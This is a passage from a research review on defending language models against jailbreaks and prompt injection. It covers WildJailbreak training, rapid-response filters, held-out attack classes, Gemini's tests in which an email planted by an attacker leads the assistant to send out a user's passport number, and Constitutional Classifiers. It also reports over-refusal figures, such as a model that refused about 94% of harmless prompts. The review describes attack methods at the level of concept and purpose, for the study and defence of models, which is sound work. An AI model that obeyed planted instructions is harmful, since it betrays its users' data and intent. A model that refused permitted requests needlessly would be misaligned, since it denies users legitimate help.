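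The contents of the collection matter as well as its size. Jiang and colleagues trained another model only on the older, famous templates. It answered 27% of the prompts based on those templates, down from 66%, but it still answered 68% of the WildJailbreak attacks, against 71% for the baseline. Training on famous jailbreaks therefore gave almost no protection against others. Even on the famous templates, the model trained on WildJailbreak did better than the model trained on them, though some users in the chat logs may well have been copying those templates.

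### What the tests could not show

The most impressive figure, the fall from 71% to 1.7%, comes from an "in-domain" test set, which Jiang and colleagues made in the same way as the training set and from the same tactics. On the same test, four versions of GPT-4 answered between 30% and 39% of the attacks, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 15%. The small fine-tuned Llama 2 probably did better than GPT-4 because it was trained on attacks from the same source, rather than because it is far more robust.

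The older templates are a better test because they come from a different source, but they too are well-known attacks that probably share many tactics with the chat logs. Unlike the later rapid-response experiments, the study did not hold out a class of attacks from training, and all its safety tests were static.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) added adaptive attacks in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. They trained two newer models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on all 262,000 pairs and attacked them with several methods. Against Llama 3.1, an adaptive method that has a second language model revise the prompt succeeded 74% of the time before the training and 67% after. The success rate of another, which generates variations on human-written templates, fell from 86% to 6%. The training seems to have worked well against attacks that started from material like that in the catalogue,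 but poorly when another model could revise the prompt freely.

A second automated judge rated the improvising attack at 42% before and 31% after, a lower risk but still only a modest improvement. Cao and colleagues also had no particular reason to get the best results from WildJailbreak, since they used it as a comparison for their own method.

Cao and colleagues also found a larger drop in general ability than Jiang and colleagues had. Llama 3.1's average score over mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 62% to 54%, while over-refusal rose by only about one percentage point. The difference may arise because Jiang and colleagues had mixed their safety data into a larger body of general training data, whereas Cao and colleagues started from finished chat models. The age of GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies these newer models were learning to imitate, may also have contributed.

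### What later open models did with it

Jiang and colleagues planned to release WildJailbreak only to researchers who accepted its terms and could justify their need for it. They believed the benefit to safety research far outweighed the added risk, but they didn't measure either one.

The Allen Institute for AI, which had helped create WildJailbreak, soon used it to train *Tulu 3*, a family of open models (Lambert and colleagues, 2024). The fine-tuning data of about 939,000 prompts included 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix, a related mixture of synthetic prompts, real conversations and human-written examples (*WildGuard*, 2024). When the researchers removed all the safety data from the 8-billion-parameter model's training, its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about level. Because they removed all the safety sets at once, the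 experiment doesn't show how much WildJailbreak contributed. They had excluded training prompts that overlapped with their tests, but they kept no safety test aside during development.

Later training also reversed some of the gain. Two stages meant to improve the model's answers more generally lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 85.5, even though the first included more WildJailbreak prompts. Unlike a software patch, which normally stays in place when developers work on another part of the program, refusal training can weaken when they train the model for something else.

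*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next generation of models. The training data for its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, included about 41,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Surprisingly, the small reasoning model refused only 39% of the prompts in WildJailbreak's own harmful test, where Jiang's model had refused 98%. A sister model that answers directly refused 69%.

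Dilution is one possible cause, since the 41,000 prompts made up only about 1.5% of the roughly 2.8 million in total. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a similar proportion, 2,000 examples among 152,000, was enough to stop nine attacks in ten. The two projects differ in many other ways, including the base model and the step-by-step reasoning, and the published results don't show which of these mattered. Still, they show that a model trained on a catalogue of attacks won't necessarily resist even those attacks.

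Ettinger and colleagues later gave their large reasoning model more reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. Afterward, it refused 72% of the harmful prompts, up from 26%, and about 8% of the harmless look-alikes, up from 0.3%. For comparison, they tested LLM360's open model K2-V2, which refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but also about 94% of the harmless ones.

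### Fewer examples, different lessons

Newer work focuses less on the number of jailbreaks and more on how the model learns to respond to them. Cao and colleagues propose training a model to summarize the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. The idea is that a harmful request is easier to spot in the answer than in a disguised prompt. A model trained this way on 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts resisted several attacks better than one trained on all 262,000 prompts with their original replies.

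In another experiment, training on 500 examples gave results close to those from the full set of 80,000, although the attacks in that comparison did not adapt to the model. The range of attacks can still matter. When Cao and colleagues added three more kinds of jailbreak to the WildJailbreak prompts, the model also became more resistant to methods left out of training.

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the method to Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers generated jailbreaks for a set of harmful requests and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. That left between 830 and 1,330 examples, all of them jailbreaks that worked on the model being trained. The study used WildJailbreak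 only for testing, measuring over-refusal with its harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses even fewer, pairing 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks from a public collection. Its test uses 100 new requests in the same format, so, like the in-domain test of 2024, it doesn't measure how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

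## Rapid response: whether a few known examples protect against unseen attacks

Jiang and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether training on known jailbreaks protects against uncatalogued kinds. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave a defender as few as one successful jailbreak of each kind and measured how many similar attacks it could then block. Studies from 2025 kept whole classes of attack out of training and tested defences against those classes.

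### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Peng and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, doubted that anyone could soon build a defence that stops every jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. The group proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears.

The method starts with a few jailbreaks that have already worked. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful reply, for example through human review, but only after it has reached the user. In a step called proliferation, a language model then generates more examples by summarising the strategy of a known jailbreak and applying it to a different harmful request. The developer uses these new examples, along with harmless prompts, to update a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers it.

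The test covered six strategies from earlier research. Some disguised the request, for instance by encoding it or placing it inside another task, and one led up to it gradually over a conversation. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues prepared a variant that the defender would not see, such as the same kind of disguise with a different code. The training examples and the two test sets each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a filter could not succeed by memorising forbidden topics. The defended models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, protected each of them. A larger Llama model made 1,000 attempts at new jailbreaks for each strategy.

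Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these examples. They retrained Llama Guard 2 on them, had a language model write text patterns that matched them, and trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. They also tried showing the filter the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and adding a safety reminder to the user's prompt.

Retraining the filter worked best. Peng and colleagues found that, with one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) for the unseen variants, averaged across the models. The text patterns also cut the success rate of the observed strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did, presumably because a pattern depends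 on wording that an attacker can change.

Proliferation with all 1,000 attempts per strategy cut the rate at which attacks got past the retrained filter from 12% to 1.3% across both test sets. It did so even though many of the generated prompts were poor imitations. Some of those meant to copy an encoding attack, for example, no longer contained the intended request. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less consistently.

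This suggests that a catalogue with one good example of each technique may be nearly as useful as one with hundreds of each, because the developer can generate the rest. It also strengthens the case for private reporting, since a single report could be enough to train on.

Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level, and refusals of ordinary WildChat questions rose only slightly. They suspect training the filter on other WildChat questions helped. But they did not separately test harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, where Jiang and colleagues had found most of the over-refusal.

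The attacks were also "unseen" only in a narrow sense, because every variant modified one of the six strategies and the filter had trained on examples of all six. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance to represent what attackers might do after the filter changed. Fixed variants are easier to defend against than an attacker who adapts, as in Google's later tests of Gemini. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks around it.

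Whether a repair comes soon enough depends on the kind of harm. The developer may block the jailbreak before a criminal who needs a long series of answers has finished, but the repair comes too late if one answer is enough. Peng and colleagues also expect the method to work better when most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of criminals. Their experiment does not test whether this condition holds, which is an empirical question about rediscovery much like the one Rescorla raised for software.

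The models in the study are now old, but *Rapid Poison* reports that the approach is part of deployed systems, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (stricter protections for more dangerous capabilities). It also reports that attackers may be able to corrupt the data used to retrain the filter.

### Leaving out a whole class

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on kinds of jailbreak missing from its training. They combined 1,483 jailbreak prompts from two earlier collections with 13,735 ordinary prompts, and trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the two apart. Over 30 runs, it detected an average of 98.3% of jailbreaks of the kinds included in its training.

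They then removed one class from the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on the missing class. They did this for the five classes with enough examples:

| Class left out of training | Broader type | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | Privilege escalation | 100% |
| Claiming a special access mode | Privilege escalation | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | Privilege escalation | 96% |
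| Playing a character | Pretending | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Its own type | 92% |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results for privilege escalation to similar prompts that remained in training. When they left out one of its three classes, the detector could still learn from the other two. Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, had no similar class in training, and the detector missed 8% of them. This fits the idea that protection weakens as attacks become less similar to those in training, but the differences are small. The detector did as well on character role-play as on simulated jailbreaking, even though leaving out character role-play removed the largest class from training.

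The labels are a more serious weakness. Hawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on a set of jailbreaks labelled by type, which included only ten ethical appeals. The classifiers then labelled the remaining jailbreaks with just over 80% accuracy, so some prompts from a class meant to be held out probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label. A prompt can also use several strategies at once, so the held-out class may not be entirely new even if the split is correct.

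The detector may also have learned to recognise a style of writing. Hawkins and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines. Many came from online communities, where people copy and modify each other's work. A prompt that used a new strategy but still mentioned the company's rules would be fairly easy to spot. The study covered only English prompts and excluded random-looking strings of characters, so it does not show how the detector would handle an attack that looks completely different.

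### Whether jailbreaks exploit the same weakness

If all jailbreaks worked by changing the same thing inside a model, a defender could study a few and repair the common cause. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a cause in five open models, including two versions of Llama. They built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the numbers the model computed while processing the prompt, before it had written anything.

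When training and test data covered the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. It was highest on Ministral, at 74% to 79%, but on Qwen 2.5 it was 41% to 51%, no better than guessing. Accuracy also varied widely by attack, and the same kind of probe could predict one missing attack well and another worse than chance.

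An earlier version of the paper, by Kirch, Field and Casper, gives a clearer comparison for one model, Google's Gemma 7B, because half the jailbreak attempts in every test had succeeded. A simple linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to an average of 64% on methods left out of its training. The accuracy of a more flexible probe fell from 87% to 59%.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. To check that their probes had found features that affect behaviour, they also used the probes to adjust the models' internal activity. The most effective type of probe reduced average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to about 5%. The features evidently did affect behaviour, even though they did not carry over reliably from one attack to another.

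Kirch and colleagues tried to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed, while Hawkins and colleagues tried only to detect attempts. This is why their results seem to conflict, even though the detector built by Hawkins and colleagues caught over 90% of every missing class. A filter that blocks every attempt does not need to know which ones would have worked, so the probe results are weaker evidence against filters than against the hope of finding and removing one underlying weakness. Kirch and colleagues also allow that a common feature may exist that their probes were unable to find.

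The results suggest caution about using a taxonomy to decide what to leave out of a training set. Wei and colleagues' two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, may be good high-level explanations without corresponding to two things a developer can repair inside a model.

### Giving the taxonomy to the judge

A defender can also use a taxonomy without training anything, by including it in the instructions to a model that looks for jailbreaks. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-5 in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They first had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome spend two hours each attacking Minerva, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, such as impersonation,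 persuasion and obfuscation, each with more specific types.

The detection test used 91 of the successful conversations. It excluded attempts to extract hidden instructions or break arbitrary rules, because it was a matter of opinion whether those were malicious. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

It recognised 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had missed before and missed 2 it had caught. It missed another 18 both times. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but the sample is small. From sampling error alone, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 20 percentage points.

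All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the test could not measure false alarms. A judge that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A list of jailbreak techniques may have made GPT-5 better at recognising attacks, or just more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that a missed attack is worse than a blocked harmless request, which is reasonable for dangerous subjects. But a service with millions of honest users would need to know how many of them it would block.

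The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using patterns they saw in the students' attacks, and tested it on some of the same attacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the taxonomy would help with techniques it doesn't contain. A better test would use new attackers and add harmless conversations that resemble jailbreaks.

A second experiment makes it less clear why the taxonomy helped. GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation. On average, it identified only 22% of the techniques at the broadest level without the taxonomy and 26% with it, and 14% and 20% at the next level down. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many attacks without recognising how they worked. The taxonomy may have helped mainly by making clearer what counts as an attack. Detection improved most, by 29 percentage points, for conversations meant to make the model state falsehoods, which a judge might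 not otherwise think of as jailbreaking.

### How far protection reaches

The evidence is strongest for variants. Peng and colleagues changed each strategy in a way the filter had not seen, and the filter still stopped most of the attacks. Protection may also extend to related classes. Hawkins and colleagues found that it did, although mislabelled examples probably inflated their results. A separate test suggests that unseen attacks can be easier to detect when they share a goal with known ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. When its developers left out one of four families of attack at a time, it caught 99.98% of the missing attacks on average, with no false alarms. But attacks in all four families had the same goal, whereas jailbreakers ask for many kinds of forbidden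 content.

A catalogue offers no dependable protection against completely new classes of jailbreak. For example, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that human attackers in longer conversations had success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks. They advise caution in comparing the two figures.

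Some newer defences do well on unfamiliar attacks without training on many attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. When trained on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.6%. In both cases, it refused about 10% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test.

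This is very different from Jiang and colleagues' result, where a model trained on plain requests still answered more than half of the disguised ones. The difference may be that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write refusals, which it could learn to associate with plainly worded requests. A method that acts on the model's internal processing may detect the harmful meaning even when the wording changes. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence for models that accept images. Its detector used no attack-specific training data, but across five kinds of attack it gave an attack a higher risk score than a safe input about 97% to 98% of the time.

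The two results weaken the claim that defenders must train on the full range of attacks. But they don't show that defenders can stop studying jailbreaks, because both groups needed a varied collection of attacks to test whether their defence worked. A catalogue may be more useful for testing a defence than for building it.

It may also help developers notice when something new has arrived, which rapid response depends on. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, start from the observation that detectors get worse as new attack methods appear. They record how prompts from each known attack method typically look inside the model. For a new prompt, they calculate how unusual it would be for each known method k:

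p_k = (1 + number of known prompts at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of known prompts set aside for comparison. If n is 99 and the new prompt is more unusual than all of them, p_k is 1/100. One unusual prompt proves little, so the detector averages the evidence, −log p_k, over the last ten prompts and finds the known method that fits them best. If even that method fits badly three times in a row, the detector raises an alarm, and every later prompt in the stream goes to a stricter review.

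This detector recognised 46% of the unfamiliar attack methods, and one that used the whole history of prompts recognised 65%. With either added, an existing filter flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. These gains are useful but modest, and they depend on a run of prompts made with the same method. An attacker who needs only one successful prompt, or who keeps changing methods, would be much harder to detect.

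## Gemini: testing defences against attackers who adapt

Jiang, Peng and their colleagues tested their defences mainly on static attacks, which are prepared in advance. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested a set of defences against both static and adaptive attacks. Several defences looked much stronger against the static attacks than against attackers who could adjust to them.

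Shi and colleagues tested prompt injections, which attackers hide in material the model reads, rather than jailbreaks. The study is still relevant to jailbreaks because both kinds of attacker look for wording that gets past a model's training and can keep looking after the developer adds a defence. Shi and colleagues also adapted one of their methods from a jailbreaking technique.

The success rates for prompt injection don't carry over to jailbreaks. Injection was harder for the attacker in one way, because the model had to issue one exact command, while a jailbreaker can settle for any of many harmful answers. Injection should also be easier to defend against, because a developer can limit what an assistant does with a stranger's text but can't have it ignore its own user.

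### A stranger's email

In the test, Gemini worked as an assistant that could read and send email or edit a calendar. Earlier in the conversation, the user had revealed something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise the latest email, which came from the attacker and contained instructions to send the passport number to the attacker's address. The attack succeeded only if Gemini issued a working command to send the correct number to that address.

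The attackers didn't know the number or what the user had said before, so the same text had to work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues created thousands of artificial conversations, used some to refine automated attacks, and scored the best attack on others. Two of the three attack methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, produced ordinary language, and the third, Beam Search, produced random-looking strings.

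At least one attack method succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every setting against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. These tests targeted the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products. The attackers could also query it thousands of times without limits or monitoring, so attacking the real product would be harder.

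### Eight defences, tested twice

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. In the static test, the attackers practised on the undefended model, and the researchers then tried those attacks on the defended one. In the adaptive test, the attackers practised on the defended model. Both tests used the calendar and a passport number, where the best attack had succeeded every time without a defence. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attack methods.

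| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Describing injections to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marking the untrusted text and telling the model not to trust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Having another model paraphrase the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Flagging statistically improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
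| Asking the same model to check for an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Having a second model check whether the response obeys the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Having a second model check whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Looking only at the best attack method hides some of the largest changes. When the defence marked the untrusted text, static attacks from Actor-Critic and Beam Search succeeded only 18% and 13% of the time. After adapting to the defence, they succeeded 82% and 65% of the time. A developer who had tested only static attacks from these two methods would have thought the marking stopped more than four in five attacks.

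Adapting did not always help the attacker. Across the 24 combinations of eight defences and three attack methods, the adaptive attack did better than the non-adaptive one in 15, equally well in one and worse in eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made it harder for the automated attackers to tell whether they were getting closer, without making the model safer. An adaptive test can therefore also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker is bad at adapting. A real attacker can use whichever attack works, so a defence should be judged by the higher of the two attack success rates, which is 68.2% for the check on whether a response obeys the untrusted text.

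Only the warning and the check against the user's request held up in both tests, and neither relies on knowing what attacks look like. The second model in the request check is given only the user's request and Gemini's actions, not the untrusted text. It can therefore flag an action that doesn't fit the request, such as sending a passport number to a stranger when the user asked for a meeting summary. This supports the view that defenders may need to understand the harm in more detail than the attacks.

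These two defences have drawbacks. The warning would hinder a user who wanted the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think that the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple scenario too closely and may struggle when an attack involves a series of commands. The team's earlier results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, so results for one model don't reliably predict those for the next.

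### Training Gemini on attacks found automatically

For Gemini 2.5, Google kept the defences outside the model and also trained the model itself on injections. Shi and colleagues wrote a wide range of conversations and used their automated attackers to find many thousands of texts that made the model misbehave. For each text, they generated a safe response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They trained the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered email but left out the calendar tool, so that they could test whether the protection extended to an unfamiliar tool.

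On old attacks, the results were impressive. The researchers had 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the new model's training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. When the attackers could practise on Gemini 2.5 itself, the improvement was much less even:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
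|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but much of the drop came from the random-looking strings, which almost stopped working. TAP worked almost as well as before against the calendar. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

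The effort an attack takes matters as well as how often it works. TAP used 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 in each setting, compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar on Gemini 2.0. These counts come from single searches, so luck may have affected them, but they don't suggest that the training made TAP use more queries.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues don't report tests of a version trained without the attacks. They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made attacks in ordinary language more effective, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. GPT-4's weakness to encoded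 jailbreaks is a similar case.

The calendar was new to the model, but Shi and colleagues used the same three attack methods to produce the training examples and to test the result. They therefore did not measure protection against a class of attack left out of training. They acknowledge this, writing that training protects against known attacks and that any protection against unknown ones is "unquantifiable".

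The training apparently did not make Gemini less useful. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at launch.

Combining the training with the warning worked best. TAP's success rate against the calendar was 94.6% with training alone and 6.2% with both. But the warning alone held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. In this setting, a short warning did more than training on thousands of attacks, though training has the advantage that users can still share their own data.

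### Earlier defences that failed when retested

The same problem had come up years earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers proposed many defences against this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how changing the picture would change the label. The researchers completely bypassed six of these seven and partly bypassed the other.

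One defence whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not refute was adversarial training, although the trained model still labelled only 47% of the altered pictures correctly. The method looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change within a fixed limit, and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. E takes the average over the training pictures. The inner part finds the most damaging change for the model as it currently stands, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand that change. As the model improves, the search has to find new attacks. Training on a finished catalogue would replace the search with a fixed list, which gets less useful as the model learns to resist it. Even with a fresh search each time, though, training on one type of change gave only limited protection against others.

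By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences for image classifiers with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, mostly with known techniques. They found that developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, so the attack was in effect static.

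*The Attacker Moves Second* reports much the same outcome from its October 2025 retest of twelve defences for language models.

A comparison by the technology company Cisco, which has a commercial interest in AI security, suggests the same for jailbreaks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models using both single prompts and longer conversations, in which an attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal. Although the title calls the attacks prompt injections, many were jailbreaks, since they came from the user and sought content such as hate speech. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the longer attacks succeeded. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18.1% and 73.3% did. Single prompts succeeded more often than longer attacks against three Amazon models, and a model's rank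 in one test did not reliably predict its rank in the other.

### A process for finding attacks

If attackers can keep producing new attacks, defenders may need a way to find them more than a complete list. Google DeepMind found its first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but Shi and colleagues say people soon could not keep up with model development. The team now runs its automated attackers against each new version.

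OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can act for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent and learn from its successes and failures. When this attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

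OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. If so, a developer can learn of some attacks without anyone publishing them. OpenAI also has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. Publishing every attack it found would reduce that advantage. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the retraining, so we can't tell how much the process helped. The company itself thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

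Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defences they studied. They were writing about image classifiers, before language models could write and revise attacks, and the Gemini results show that automated attackers can now find many weaknesses. But the eight combinations in which those attackers did worse after adapting suggest that Tramèr and colleagues were partly right. A person who understands how a defence works may find a weakness that an automated search misses.

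Attacks written by people also help to build the automated attackers. The security company Gray Swan collects attacks from volunteers and professionals through its online Arena and, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, uses them to train Shade, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in other systems. Gray Swan's Andy Zou estimates in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on other models. Attacks found on one company's model can therefore help another company test its own. They would also help attackers, which is a reason for companies to share them privately.

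### Where Gemini and its rivals stand

Google's models seem to have improved a good deal since Gemini 2.5. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

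In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, attackers allowed up to 15 prompt injection attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. These were the best results, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had the worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

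Google's lead would mean more if the test had allowed more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after a hundred attempts would have been about 99%. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, so we can't calculate a more persistent attacker's success rate from a result at 15 attempts.

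Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known injections, while Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 before further safeguards were applied. Ranking the models by these numbers would penalise Anthropic for running the harder test. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called that model's resistance to injection "world class" after reading Google's safety report, but complained that the report sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always won.

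Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but not completely so. Forbes BiH lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its clients, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what they report. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign that Gray Swan favoured Nvidia.

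The tracker's findings on jailbreaks were less encouraging. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened when attackers kept up the pressure.

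## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering by forbidden content instead of known attacks

The two defences that held up best in Google's tests did not depend on knowing what attacks look like. Anthropic had already applied a similar idea to jailbreaks in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that learn from written rules about forbidden content. An attacker can word a request in many ways, but a useful answer about making a chemical weapon has to contain certain information. A filter that recognises this information might stop a new jailbreak.

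### From written rules to filters

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted subjects. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits subjects such as school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

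Sharma and colleagues used a language model without the usual refusal training to write prompts and answers on these subjects. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two filters on these examples and a pool of harmless text.

The input filter checks each prompt. After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. Stopping it doesn't help if the user has already read the dangerous part, but in a test on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the filter acted too late in only 1.17% of cases.

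Training examples based on the list of permitted subjects improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about everything else without refusing more requests from honest users. Jiang and colleagues had also found that harmless examples made their model harder to attack.

### Where known jailbreaks still come in

Some of the styles used to vary the training examples came from known jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues varied the examples in more ways, the filters generally became more robust. But some of those variations were ordinary translations and paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show how much the jailbreak styles contributed.

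For the first version of the filters, the researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to write new attacks. They dropped these attacks from the second version because the supposedly harmless examples this process produced were too similar to the forbidden ones.

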